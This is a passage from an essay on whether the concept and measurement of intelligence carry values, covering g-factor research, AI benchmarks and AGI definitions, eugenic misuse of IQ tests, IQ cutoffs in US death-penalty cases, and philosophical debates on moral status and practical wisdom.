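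Warne and Burningham's *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019) tries to avoid such disputes by studying *g* instead of "intelligence". Russell Warne argues in *Is intelligence just a Western concept*, an article on the website of the test-maker RIOT IQ, that researchers derive *g* "statistically – not verbally", so its existence doesn't depend on whether cultures define intelligence in the same way. He and Cassidy Burningham collected 97 samples of test results from 52,340 people in 31 non-Western, non-industrialised countries, and found *g* in 94 of the samples.

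They were also unimpressed by surveys of what different cultures believe about intelligence. In a passage that Warne annotated on the website Hypothesis (2019), they compared treating such beliefs as evidence about intelligence to treating widespread belief in elves as evidence that elves exist. The comparison works against anyone who thinks a survey can reveal how the mind is organised, but less well against Curry, who thinks the meaning of the everyday word partly depends on what people consider worth solving. Believing in elves doesn't make them exist, but a community's standards can help determine whether a word of this kind applies, as they do when people call a gesture rude.

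Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* solves the problem only at the top of the hierarchy of mental abilities. It does not determine how many broad abilities lie below it or where one ends and another begins. Deary observes that the number, names and content of these broad abilities vary with the tests researchers use. He also reports a long-standing worry that *g* itself might vary from one set of tests to another.

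Warne's best evidence against this last worry is that some of the data came from researchers who doubted the existence or importance of *g*, including Sternberg. They had good reason to include tasks that would produce a separate factor, yet nearly all their data still produced *g*. *g* is therefore unlikely to reflect only the preferences of people who believe in it. But even the sceptics chose from tasks they regarded as mental, and the Usenge results show that people can have useful practical knowledge without scoring high on the other tasks.

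Researchers also tend to return to the everyday word once the statistics are finished. Alex Fradera, summarising the study for the British Psychological Society, reports that Warne and Burningham doubted whether anyone would ever settle what the culturally loaded term "intelligence" means. Yet in Utah Valley University's *UVU psychology research determines universality of intelligence*, Warne told the public that "intelligence exists in many — perhaps all — cultures". The data show that scores on mental tests correlate in many cultures, but the move to *g* was supposed to avoid the question of whether this amounts to *intelligence*.

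### Choosing a subject and reaching a finding

A more general reply applies to every science. Astronomers track asteroids partly because they don't want one to hit the Earth, but this preference has no effect on an asteroid's orbit. Similarly, psychologists might study reasoning because they value it and still discover facts that don't depend on their values. Course notes from Middlebury College argue that value judgements cannot be evidence for a theory, because a claim that something ought to be the case implies nothing about whether it *is* the case.

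Anderson's position is less opposed to this than it may sound. As Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li present her argument, she can accept that value-neutral facts exist, because her point is that scientists must still decide which facts are significant enough to look for. In later work, Anderson called for criteria to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate uses of values in science, and she criticised her own field for mostly taking value judgements for granted. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also keep a limited form of neutrality, in which researchers who have chosen their tasks and standards should judge the results only by considerations that help them get at the truth.

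But measuring intelligence differs from tracking an asteroid, because the choice of tasks helps determine what an intelligence score is, whereas astronomers' interests don't determine what an orbit is. Suppose Ana scores 80 for vocabulary and 60 for puzzles, while Ben scores 62 and 76. If both tests count equally, Ana has the higher average, 70 to 69. If puzzles count double, Ben has the higher average, about 71 to 67. Both rankings are correct for the weighting they use, but we can't tell from the four scores which one deserves the name "intelligence".

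Factor analysis provides weights that no one chooses directly, although they depend on which tests are in the set. Boring also observed that different tests rank people in nearly the same order, which suggests that large reversals are uncommon. So the values behind the choice of tasks probably affect the broad ranking less than they affect what is included and how people with uneven abilities rank.

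### Validation and feedback

Test-makers need evidence that a score means something outside the test. The psychologist Arthur Jensen held that IQ tests are valid if they improve predictions of how well people perform in a larger and more important sphere of activity. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li focus on the word "important". Researchers commonly point out that IQ predicts health, education and occupational achievement, and these outcomes matter because people value them. If researchers had tried to predict patience with small children instead, they might have kept different tests.

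A correlation between IQ and income is still a fact, and even someone who despises money can confirm it. People can also care about outcomes that aren't good. A gang, for example, could validate a test by checking whether it predicts which recruits avoid arrest. So this premise shows that test-makers have interests, but not that their tests favour good ends.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li have a stronger argument about standards of evidence, which philosophers call the argument from inductive risk. When a mistake would do great harm, people should demand better evidence before acting. A test used to decide which school a child attends should meet a higher standard than one that volunteers take for a laboratory study, and nobody can set that standard without judging how bad the possible mistakes are. Psychologists could report the margin of error and leave the decision, along with the value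 judgement, to schools. But a publisher that sells the test for use in schools has already judged it good enough for that purpose.

The feedback premise concerns the effects of using a test. If a school gives better teaching to children with high scores, the teaching may raise their later scores, and the first test then appears to have identified their potential. Teachers' low expectations can have a similar effect by discouraging pupils, which Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li discuss mainly in relation to Black students in the United States.

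The feedback can also affect whole societies. James Flynn documented the large rise in average IQ test performance during the 20th century and attributed it to changing social priorities about which mental problems are worth solving. On his account, people got better at the problems industrial societies gave them reason to practise.

But researchers can investigate these causal claims without making ethical judgements. Mistaking the effect of better teaching for a difference in ability is bad science by ordinary standards. Feedback is a good reason to use tests carefully, but it is weaker evidence that the *concept* of intelligence contains values.

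### Strong, fast and healthy

The argument's four premises also hold for a less contentious word, such as "strong". People usually use it as praise. They have to decide whether strength means lifting a very heavy weight once or carrying a lighter one all day. A fire service might validate its strength test by checking whether high scorers can carry an injured person down a ladder, which matters because people want firefighters to rescue them. A coach who picks the strongest children for extra training will make them stronger still. If the premises show that intelligence is value-laden, they show the same of strength.

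Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li could accept this, since their definition of ethical values is broad enough to cover a coach's preferences. But "value-laden" would then be a much less striking description, because it would also apply to a grip-strength reading, which few people would think expresses a political view.

Comparing "intelligent" with "fast" helps explain why intelligence seems more contentious. A cheetah runs at more metres per second than a tortoise, whatever anyone thinks of running. People only have to choose which distances matter when they ask a broader question, such as who the best runner is, because a sprinter will beat a marathon runner over 100 metres and lose to her over 42 kilometres. Strength in a single lift can likewise be measured in kilograms. Intelligence has no comparable unit. Psychologists can time a person's reactions in milliseconds, but hardly anyone would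 call that alone intelligence. They have to combine different tasks from the start, so the result depends much more on which tasks they choose.

"Healthy" seems to be evaluative in a deeper way. The World Health Organization defines health as a state of complete physical, mental and social well-being, and well-being is good for the person who has it. Little of that definition would remain without the evaluation, whereas "intelligent" without the praise would still describe things a person can do, such as learning quickly and spotting patterns. Intelligence therefore depends on more choices than strength does, but it doesn't include a good end by definition, as health does here.

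The argument refutes neutrality in measurement, because people have to choose the tasks, the outcomes and the standard of evidence, and they can't make all of these choices using statistics alone. The argument doesn't refute neutrality in content, because a definition can praise skill without mentioning a good end, and it has no bearing on motivation. The feedback premise does concern effects, but they are the effects of *testing* people, which would disappear if everyone stopped using tests, while the effects of intelligence itself would remain.

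Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li draw a similar distinction in an appendix. A hammer is neutral in the sense that someone can use it to hang a picture or to hurt somebody. They are discussing a different sense of neutrality, which concerns the values that scientists may use in their reasoning. Someone who says that intelligence is a tool for both good and bad ends can therefore accept their main conclusion.

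### Values in AI benchmarks

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li wrote mainly for AI researchers, who face the same choices when they build benchmarks. A benchmark combines a set of tasks with a way of scoring them. SuperGLUE, an influential benchmark from 2019, averaged a system's scores on eight language tasks to measure progress towards general-purpose language understanding. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues objected that the tasks seemed to have been chosen largely for convenience. For HELM, a benchmark from 2022, the designers instead chose tasks for their social importance, including the detection of toxic language. They also published the gaps in their selection so that others could revise it.

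Validation involves similar decisions. A toxicity detector may do well on its benchmark but badly on speech from another country, so designers have to decide whose speech matters. Even a single overall score reflects a preference, because it makes systems easy to rank but hides trade-offs between abilities.

The choice of tasks arguably matters more for AI than for people, since developers build systems to do well on benchmarks. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involved matching sequences of text. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li ask how far this helped transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, displace other designs. They also point out that image-recognition systems rely more on texture and less on shape than people do, and that common benchmarks didn't penalise this.

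This suspicion is reasonable but hard to test. Other designs might have done as well with the same money and attention, or transformers might have done best on any sensible set of tasks. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li acknowledge that nobody knows how well some rival approaches would perform with comparable resources.

### From benchmarks to AGI

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) extends the argument to definitions of AGI. It argues that the concept of AGI involves two value judgements, one about what counts as intelligence and one about which technologies are worth building. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Skill at unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, doesn't count under this definition. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in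 which a system must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months, which it could presumably do by selling something harmful.

Another choice is whether to include physical tasks. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested a test in which a machine has to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. "Levels of AGI", a framework from Google DeepMind, leaves out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that it doesn't explain why, and argue that making coffee is no harder to assess than many mental tasks.

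The framework's designers first aimed only to give researchers a common language for comparing systems. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this a deflationary approach and compare it to treating *g* as shorthand for a set of correlations, without claiming that it causes them. They argue that the framework didn't stay deflationary. Its designers rejected purely economic definitions because people also value other things, even though these are harder to measure.

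However, not every choice in a definition has to be ethical. In a footnote, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give a purely scientific reason for not ruling on whether AGI requires human-like mental processes. Whether a machine needs such processes to match human performance is an open question, and researchers shouldn't settle open questions by definition. If scientific reasons can decide this point, they may be able to decide others.

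In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) try to separate praise from description. They admit that their label "True Intelligence" is evaluative, since it implies that other systems are not truly intelligent, but they maintain that their five conditions are not evaluative. One condition is that a system combines information from different senses in a shared representation, and people can judge this whether or not they approve of the system. This is separability in practice, and it seems to hold for each condition taken alone. A critic can still ask why these five conditions, and not five others, should earn a system the label.

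### Should schools stop using the word?

If people can't easily remove the praise that a word carries, they can stop using the word. Gatley (2025) recommends this for schools in *Education without intelligence*. She used to teach in England, where new pupils took computer-based tests of general ability. Her schools turned the results into target grades, showed these to the pupils, and used them to judge how much "value" teachers had added. Later tests contributed to the predicted grades that universities saw.

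Gatley uses conceptual engineering, a method for judging whether a concept serves a justified purpose well and, if not, whether people should repair, replace or abandon it. She counts an educational concept as defective if it is bad for the pupil or for society. In schools, the two main purposes of the concept of intelligence are to select pupils for limited places and to find those who need support.

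She argues that it serves both badly. Dyslexia, for example, doesn't correlate with intelligence, so a general test is a poor way to find dyslexic pupils. She also cites a 1979 study in which children did the same task in different materials. English children did better with pen and paper, Zambian children did better with wire, and the two groups did equally well with clay. Pupils with low scores may also lose confidence and opportunities.

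Gatley considers three ways to revise the concept of intelligence. Michael Hand defines intelligence as an aptitude for theory-heavy activities, which teachers would judge by watching pupils learn over time. Gatley objects that this replaces the biases of tests with the biases of teachers. Howard Gardner recognises several intelligences, including musical and bodily ones. She replies that most of them correlate closely with general intelligence, so the same pupils would tend to rank highest, and that schools value the exceptions less. Catherine Malabou regards intelligence as a changeable process that belongs to communities rather than individuals. Gatley thinks this avoids the harms but also stops the concept from identifying particular children who need help.

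She thinks schools should instead assess competence, meaning how good someone is at a particular thing at a particular time. If a pupil who wants to study medicine does badly in a science test, a teacher can discuss what went wrong and how to improve. But if a general ability test predicts low grades for that pupil, the teacher can say little except that the pupil should aim lower.

This example is persuasive about how to talk to pupils, but less so about selection. Science results also reflect family income and school quality. Supporters of general ability tests want to use them partly to find able pupils who were badly taught, and a test of current competence could miss these pupils. Gatley answers that the existing tests don't remove such influences either, but she offers no direct comparison to show that competence tests would be fairer.

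Gatley limits her proposal to education. Her argument also differs from Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li's because much of it would still hold even if a test were perfectly accurate and unbiased. Teachers already avoid calling pupils stupid, and she thinks that praising some pupils for a supposedly fixed trait inevitably disparages the others.

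## Whether a test score says anything about worth or blame

Gatley complained that praising some pupils for their intelligence disparages the rest. Whether a low score gives an observer reason to think less of a person depends on what the observer infers from it. The observer might conclude that the person is more likely to behave badly, which is a judgement about character; that the person deserves less blame for behaving badly, which concerns responsibility; or that the person's life matters less, which concerns moral standing. An observer can accept one of these conclusions and reject the others.

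### Character

Terman (1916) made the boldest inference about character. In *The Uses of Intelligence Tests*, the opening chapter of his manual, he wrote that moral judgement, like business judgement, "is a function of intelligence". He argued that morality requires both the ability to foresee and weigh the consequences of one's behaviour and the willingness and capacity to restrain oneself. He explained intelligent criminals as people who had foresight without restraint, but he thought restraint couldn't exist without foresight. He concluded that people he called "feeble-minded", a clinical term of the time that covered adults who performed like children of 12 or younger, were all "at least potential criminals".

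The weak step in the argument is the claim that restraint requires foresight. A girl who stops herself from hitting her brother because she hates to see him cry isn't calculating distant consequences. Terman's own test also counts against him, because he expected ordinary eight-year-olds to know that they should overlook an accidental blow from a playmate. An adult with a mental age of ten should know it too.

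Terman's evidence came mostly from surveys of prisons and reformatories. The proportion of inmates whom testers classed as feeble-minded ranged from about 16 per cent at a women's institution in New York to about half at a reformatory in Indiana. Terman called such differences "minor discrepancies", but a threefold spread suggests that the testers were not all applying the same standard, or that the institutions held very different people. One Chicago survey of 564 prostitutes included no mental tests, and Terman inferred from the women's schooling that half or more were feeble-minded.

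He also relied on family histories. A soldier called Martin Kallikak had 480 known descendants through a "feeble-minded" girl he met in a tavern, and 143 of them were supposedly feeble-minded, compared with none of his 496 descendants through a respectable wife. But many of these people must have died before intelligence tests existed, so the researchers had to classify them some other way. If they went by reputation, a disreputable life could count as evidence of both low intelligence and immorality, and the two would be bound to go together. The two branches also grew up in very different circumstances.

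Terman predicted that testing would bring tens of thousands of people under the "surveillance and protection of society" and reduce "the reproduction of feeble-mindedness". Eugenicists, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, got this aim written into law. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a Virginia statute that let the state sterilise people in its institutions. Virginia had chosen a young woman named Carrie Buck for sterilisation. Testers put her mental age at nine and her mother's at just under eight. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough", and that it was better to prevent such people from having children than to wait to execute the children for crime.

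The third generation was Buck's baby, Vivian, whom a social worker had judged not quite normal when she was a few months old. Vivian later made her school's honour roll, according to the legal historian Paul Lombardo in *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (2008). He also argues that Buck's pregnancy, which the state had treated as a sign of immorality, resulted from rape. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws. Terman's own views shifted from heredity towards environment over the next few decades, according to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024).

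### What follows from misuse

Cave places this episode in a much longer history of using intelligence to justify rule. Plato's philosopher kings were a radical proposal, but a generation later Aristotle defended the existing hierarchy, arguing that people who lacked reason were slaves by nature. For most of the next two thousand years, Cave says, Europeans justified power mainly by inheritance or divine right and valued piety above mental ability. They appealed to intellect again when they needed to justify colonial conquest. They used their technology to conquer other peoples, then cited that technology as proof that they had superior minds and were therefore entitled to conquer.

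In the 19th century, Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", argued that the poor were poor because they had inherited less ability. Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist, used the test results of American army recruits to rank "Nordic" people above other Europeans and put Black Americans at the bottom. His 1923 book contributed to much stricter immigration laws. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

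Cave adds that this history "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise", and he takes no position on the science of general intelligence. He is right to add this caveat, because an accurate map is still accurate when an invading army uses it. But the history is a good reason to examine the evidence closely when researchers from a ruling group find that their group deserves to rule, and in Brigham's case the evidence failed.

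The argument that more intelligent people may rule less intelligent people also assumes that intelligence confers a right to rule, which no evidence about intelligence could establish. Thomas Jefferson rejected this assumption in an 1809 letter to Henri Grégoire, although he enslaved people himself. He wrote that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make Newton lord of anyone else's person or property. This objection would hold even if intelligence tests were perfect.

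### Responsibility

Courts in the United States have drawn almost the opposite conclusion from Terman's about people with very low scores. Daryl Atkins and an accomplice robbed an airman, Eric Nesbitt, and shot him eight times. A psychologist for the defence measured Atkins's IQ at 59. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that executing people with intellectual disability is cruel and unusual punishment, which the Constitution forbids. They based this partly on how much such people are to blame for their crimes.

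1. The severity of a punishment should depend on how culpable the offender is, and only the most culpable murderers may receive a death sentence.
2. Culpability depends partly on the ability to process information, learn from experience, reason logically and control impulses.
3. People with intellectual disability have, by definition, less of these abilities.
4. They are therefore less culpable than the average murderer, who is himself not culpable enough for a death sentence.

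The U.S. Supreme Court made clear that lower culpability is not innocence. People with intellectual disability often know right from wrong, and a state may still convict and imprison them for life. The Court also found no evidence that they are more likely than others to commit crimes, although they often act on impulse and tend to follow others in groups. It treated these traits as a reason for leniency, whereas Terman had started from much the same psychology of weak foresight and self-control and treated it as a reason for suspicion.

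The Court had other reasons for the ban. It doubted that the threat of execution deters people who have trouble connecting it with what they are about to do. It also feared mistakes, since defendants with intellectual disability may confess to crimes they didn't commit, give their lawyers less help and appear to lack remorse. A jury might even take the disability as a sign that the defendant will be dangerous. This worry helps explain why the Court made a rule for the whole group instead of leaving each jury to decide how much a disability reduced the blame.

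An IQ test contributes only to the third step of the argument about blame, and it isn't enough to establish that step, because the usual clinical definition of intellectual disability also requires serious difficulty with everyday skills (adaptive functioning) and onset before the age of 18. The moral judgements are in the first two steps and come from the law, so a test score can determine whether a state may execute someone even though the test itself has no moral content.

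### A score of 72

An IQ of 70 is the usual boundary for intellectual disability, so a few points can matter a great deal. Florida once refused to hear any other evidence of disability unless a defendant had scored 70 or below. Freddie Lee Hall had taken nine IQ tests in 40 years, with scores from 60 to 80, but a court had excluded the two below 70 for evidentiary reasons. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule because it treated an imprecise measurement as exact.

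Suppose, as in the Court's example, that a defendant scores 72 on a test with a five-point margin of error. His true score, meaning his average over very many independent tests, plausibly lies between 67 and 77. This range includes the boundary of 70, so under *Hall* a court must let him present other evidence, such as school records and testimony about how he copes with daily life.

Even so, his true score is probably above 70. If the margin is a 95 per cent confidence interval, it covers about two standard errors on each side, so one standard error is about 2.5 points. Assuming that errors follow a bell curve and that the score is the only evidence, the chance that his true score is 70 or lower is about 21 per cent. He would lose if he had to prove from this score alone that he was more likely than not below the boundary, but the state would lose if it had to rule that possibility out.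 Choosing between these two rules means deciding how bad it would be to execute someone by mistake, which can't be calculated from the score.

With a five-point margin of error, a court can decide the question against a defendant on the score alone only if the score is above 75. About 2.3 per cent of the general population score 70 or below, and about 4.8 per cent score 75 or below, so the margin roughly doubles the share of people who could present further evidence.

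Bobby Moore scored 74 on an IQ test, with a range of 69 to 79. A Texas court decided that his true score was in the upper part of that range because he had probably been depressed and made little effort. In *Moore v. Texas*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2017) ruled that the state had to account for the test's standard error and go on to consider his adaptive functioning. Two years later, the Court concluded that Moore was intellectually disabled.

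### Five scores above 70

Neither case settled what to do when someone has several scores. Joseph Clifton Smith, who murdered Durk Van Dam in Alabama in 1997, had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on IQ tests. The score of 72 came from a test with a standard error of three points, so the psychologist who gave it said his IQ could be as low as 69. A federal court said the case was close, looked at his adaptive functioning and found him intellectually disabled. Alabama appealed.

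On 21 May 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in *Hamm v. Smith* without ruling on how to combine scores. The decision in Smith's favour therefore stands, and Alabama can't execute him. The Court didn't announce the vote, but The New Republic infers from the separate opinions that it was five to four.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, objected to any approach that relies on the bottom of the range around a person's lowest score. He imagined a defendant who took a test every year at school and scored 71 once, in the 80s once, and from 90 to 100 the other ten times. Nobody would seriously think this person's true IQ was 70 or below. Alito was right about the statistics, because the true score is more likely to be near the middle of a range than at its edge. Smith's median score was 74 and his average was 74.6.

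But Smith's scores were all close together, unlike those in Alito's example. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the dismissal, cited experts who say that when several scores cluster near the boundary, the true score may be lower than any of them. This is partly because scoring about 75 on five tests is rarer than scoring about 75 on one, which a composite score takes into account. Smith's five scores fall short of 100 by a total of 127 points. If every pair of tests correlated at 0.85, the total would vary √(5 + 20 × 0.85), or about 4.7, times as much as a single score. Dividing 127 by 4.7 gives 27, so his composite IQ would be about 73, which is lower than his average but still above 70. None of the experts at his hearing calculated a composite.

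The lower courts had considered whether Smith kept a bank account and how well he could shop for groceries. Alito also made the moral objection that such details have much less to do with blame than whether a defendant could control his actions and understand their consequences, which juries could consider directly before *Atkins*. That is a fair criticism of the evidence as a measure of guilt, but courts use it to establish whether someone has a disability, and daily life can reveal limitations that a test misses.

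The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) notes that Congress could restrict federal executions further, for example by setting limits at particular IQ scores. Congress could choose 80 without disputing any of psychologists' findings about people who score 75.

### Moral standing

Reducing someone's blame can look like a judgement that they matter less. Justice Clarence Thomas made this accusation in *Hamm*, writing that *Atkins* degrades people with mild intellectual disability by putting them on a level with "infants, imbeciles, and domestic animals", a phrase he borrowed from C. S. Lewis. His objection is weakened by the fact that *Atkins* bars only their execution and still allows other punishment. In *Hall*, the U.S. Supreme Court also described executing them as a violation of their "inherent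 dignity as a human being". On this view, a defendant's disability reduces his blame without reducing his worth.

Some philosophers connect moral standing with mental capacities. Peter Singer, in *Practical Ethics*, and Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), defend versions of the following argument.

1. If one being has a higher moral status than another, some morally relevant difference between them must explain why.
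2. Belonging to a particular species is not such a difference in itself, just as belonging to a particular race is not.
3. The best explanation of why most humans have a higher status than animals is that they have greater mental capacities, such as self-awareness and the ability to make plans for the future.
4. Some humans with the most profound cognitive disabilities have these capacities to no greater degree than some animals do.
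5. Those humans therefore do not have a higher moral status than those animals.

Singer holds that equal suffering deserves equal consideration whoever feels it, so a disabled person's pain counts no less than anyone else's. He uses mental capacities mainly to explain why killing some beings is worse than killing others. He wants people to treat animals better without treating disabled people worse. McMahan also thinks beliefs about animals need to change, but he accepts that some humans have a lower status than most people suppose.

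Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, replied to McMahan in *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (2005) and later debated both men. She disputes the fourth premise on factual grounds. Sesha doesn't speak, but she loves music and responds warmly to the people around her. Kittay objects that philosophers compare people like Sesha with animals while knowing very little about such people. Her objection is a good reason to distrust confident comparisons, but it can't defeat the argument alone, because the argument would need only one human whose capacities really were that limited.

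Kittay therefore rejects the third premise too. She argues that moral status need not depend on an individual's own abilities and can also come from relationships. Everyone is some mother's child, and a parent can't raise a child successfully unless other people recognise that the child is worth caring for. McMahan answers that relationships give special reasons to the people in them, so Kittay has strong duties to Sesha that a stranger doesn't share. Kittay thinks this overlooks parents' demand that strangers treat the child as somebody whose care matters.

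In reply to the second premise, Kittay argues that belonging to the human species is more like belonging to a family than to a race. People don't have to pass a test of ability to belong to a family, and caring especially about one's relatives isn't bigotry. But racists have also described their race as a kind of family. Kittay therefore needs a reason why the human family should matter morally when the racial one shouldn't, and her critics doubt that she has found one that doesn't already assume all humans have equal status.

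The capacities view has its own difficulty with equality. If greater mental capacities raise a being's status, it isn't obvious why they should stop doing so at the level of an ordinary adult. Defenders usually reply that everyone above a certain threshold has the same status. John Rawls compared this kind of equality to being inside a circle, where a point near the edge is as much inside as the centre. McMahan has acknowledged that such a threshold is hard to justify. Without one, however, the argument would suggest that a brilliant person's life is worth more than an average person's, which hardly anyone on either side wants to accept.

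Even if the capacities view is right, an IQ score is the wrong way to apply it. The people Singer and McMahan have in mind generally can't take an IQ test at all. Someone who can sit through an hour of questions, ask how he did and worry about the answer is plainly aware of himself and his future, whether he scores 60 or 160.

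## Accounts that build good ends into intelligence

IQ tests don't measure what people use their minds for. Some philosophers and psychologists think this is the most important part, and have described kinds of intelligence, or qualities close to it, that require good ends. A tyrant might learn quickly, read people accurately, plan years ahead and correct his own mistakes, all to keep a country in fear. Anyone who builds good ends into intelligence has to call him unintelligent, which sounds odd, or find another name for what he lacks.

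### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal we set ourselves. It deserves praise if the goal is noble, but is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires a good goal, which moral virtue provides, and makes a person take the right means to it.

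Wisdom therefore depends on cleverness. Someone who wants to help a sick neighbour but gives her the wrong medicine has a good goal but fails to achieve it. Cleverness doesn't depend on wisdom, because it is only skill at achieving a goal, whether the goal is good or bad.

Aristotle also claims, more ambitiously, that a bad person cannot be practically wise. Practical reasoning, he argues, starts from a premise about what is best, and only a good person sees this premise correctly, because wickedness "causes us to be deceived about the starting-points of action". Valid reasoning from a mistaken premise carries the mistake into the conclusion. He describes a bad man who calculates correctly and gets what he set out to get, but has got himself "a great evil". Aristotle does not count this as excellent deliberation. He also excludes cases where people reach a good result through false reasoning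 or take too long to reach it.

The claim about wickedness is open to doubt, because the tyrant might know that mercy is better than cruelty and not care. Aristotle recognises people who know better and give in to appetite, but this tyrant is calm and has no regrets. To exclude him, Aristotle has to hold that anyone who really saw the good would want it, and Plato's clever rogue left open whether that is true. A reader who doubts it can still keep the distinction by making good ends part of the definition of practical wisdom. The tyrant would then lack practical wisdom even if he saw the good as clearly as anyone.

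Aristotle also discusses the well-meaning fool, whom Kant does not consider. He says people can be brave or fair by nature, but without reason these dispositions can do harm, just as a strong body moving without sight may stumble badly. He concludes that full virtue and practical wisdom require each other.

### What ordinary people count as intelligent

Everyday speakers may not make Aristotle's distinction. In *People's Conceptions of Intelligence*, Sternberg (1980) reported three experiments that he and his colleagues published as a journal article the next year. They asked people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains to list behaviours typical of intelligence or a lack of it. Experts on intelligence and members of the public then rated the behaviours.

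The public's ratings fell into three groups, summarised in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* (Sternberg, 1985). Practical problem-solving included reasoning logically and seeing all aspects of a problem. Verbal ability included speaking clearly and conversing well. Social competence included accepting others for what they are, admitting mistakes and taking an interest in the world at large. The experts' ratings produced similar groups.

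The tyrant would score well on the first two groups and badly on at least part of the third. But the researchers had asked what was typical of an *ideally* intelligent person, and the word "ideally" may have led people to add qualities they simply admire. Social competence also doesn't require kindness. *A Model of How Shifting Intelligence Drives Social Movements* quotes the psychologist E. L. Thorndike's definition of social intelligence as the ability "to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls", and a successful tyrant is very good at managing people.

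In the 1985 study, 285 professors of art, business, philosophy and physics, along with 30 residents of New Haven, rated how typical various behaviours were of an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person. In every group except the philosophers, ratings for intelligence and wisdom matched each other more closely than either matched ratings for creativity. The business professors tended to regard creative behaviour as unwise. People therefore seem to treat intelligence and wisdom as closely related, though the response rate to the mailed questionnaires was low, so the professors who answered may not have been typical.

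Studies in Africa have found a closer link between intelligence and good conduct. Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues (2001), in *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence*, examined four words that Luo people in rural Kenya use when they judge one another's minds. Sternberg (2002), in *Cultural Explorations of Human Intelligence Around the World*, translates them as follows:

- *rieko*: knowledge and skills
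- *luoro*: respect
- *winjo*: understanding how to handle real-life problems
- *paro*: initiative

Peers, teachers and adults in the community rated children on these qualities. The four words appeared to express two kinds of competence, one cognitive and the other social and emotional. Only ratings of *rieko* correlated with scores on Western ability tests and with achievement in English and mathematics.

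The psychologist Robert Serpell studied the word *nzelu* among the Chewa people of Zambia. *Intelligence and Schooling*, a review of his book, quotes his conclusion that the word covers roughly what English speakers call wisdom, cleverness and responsibility. He described its main thrust as "a conflation of cognitive alacrity with social responsibility", so someone quick-witted but unreliable would fall short of *nzelu*.

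Responsibility doesn't seem to be part of the idea of intelligence everywhere. In *Global minds*, Elansary, Aleghfeli and colleagues (2026) analysed interviews from 2016 and 2017 with 131 people caring for children under three in Brazil, Ghana, Guatemala, Hong Kong and Lebanon. Caregivers in all five places mentioned communication when asked what makes a child smart. A sense of responsibility emerged as a theme only in Ghana, where one mother gave the examples of washing dirty bowls and sweeping the compound. These were convenience samples, and people may expect different things of toddlers and adults.

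### Rival concepts or different words?

Suppose a boy is quick at sums but never helps anyone. An English examiner calls him intelligent, and a Chewa elder says he lacks *nzelu*. They could agree about everything the boy can do and fails to do. Serpell noted that Chewa speakers contrast *-chenjela* with *-tumikila*, which seem to correspond to cleverness and responsibility, although the full meaning of *nzelu* includes both. He warned against equating *nzelu* with the English word "intelligence". As with Curry's teacher and uncle, neither is wrong about the boy, but here that is because they are mostly using different words.

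The Luo results support this interpretation. If respect and quickness were the same quality, ratings of both should predict test scores, but only ratings of *rieko* did. Grouping four Luo words under the English heading "intelligence" was also partly the researchers' decision. The English words "bright", "respectful" and "enterprising" could be grouped under one heading too.

But some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on what the words meant, because people would still differ over which qualities schools should reward, for example with a place at secondary school. Sternberg describes a study of 359 parents from different ethnic groups in San Jose, California, in which children did better at school the more closely their parents' idea of intelligence matched the teachers'. *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*, a review of African research, objects that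 Western researchers have validated their models against outcomes such as income and health, which mainly benefit the individual. It proposes that an African model should include a duty to protect others from harm.

### Sternberg's common good

Sternberg's own theory at first included no such duty. In the 2002 article, he defined "successful intelligence" as the ability to achieve success in life by one's own standards, within one's society and culture. A tyrant who always wanted to rule, and now does, meets this definition. Under the theory, reshaping one's surroundings is also a use of intelligence, so the changes he has made to his country count too.

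Sternberg dealt with good ends separately, in his theory of wisdom. His balance theory, published in 1998, defines wisdom as applying what one knows, guided by values, to achieve a common good. A wise person balances their own interests, other people's interests and those of larger wholes, such as a community or the natural environment, over the short and long term. They also have to choose whether to adapt to their surroundings, change them or leave. On this theory the tyrant is successful but unwise, because he gives his own interests nearly all the weight. Aristotle's account similarly makes him clever but unwise.

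Sternberg later made the common good part of his definition of intelligence. In *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021), he contrasted the rise in IQ test performance that Flynn documented, about 30 points over the 20th century, with how little humanity did about problems such as climate change and pollution. He concluded that psychologists had been measuring the wrong thing, and that intelligence should mean adapting in ways that serve a common good, a definition that does make the tyrant unintelligent.

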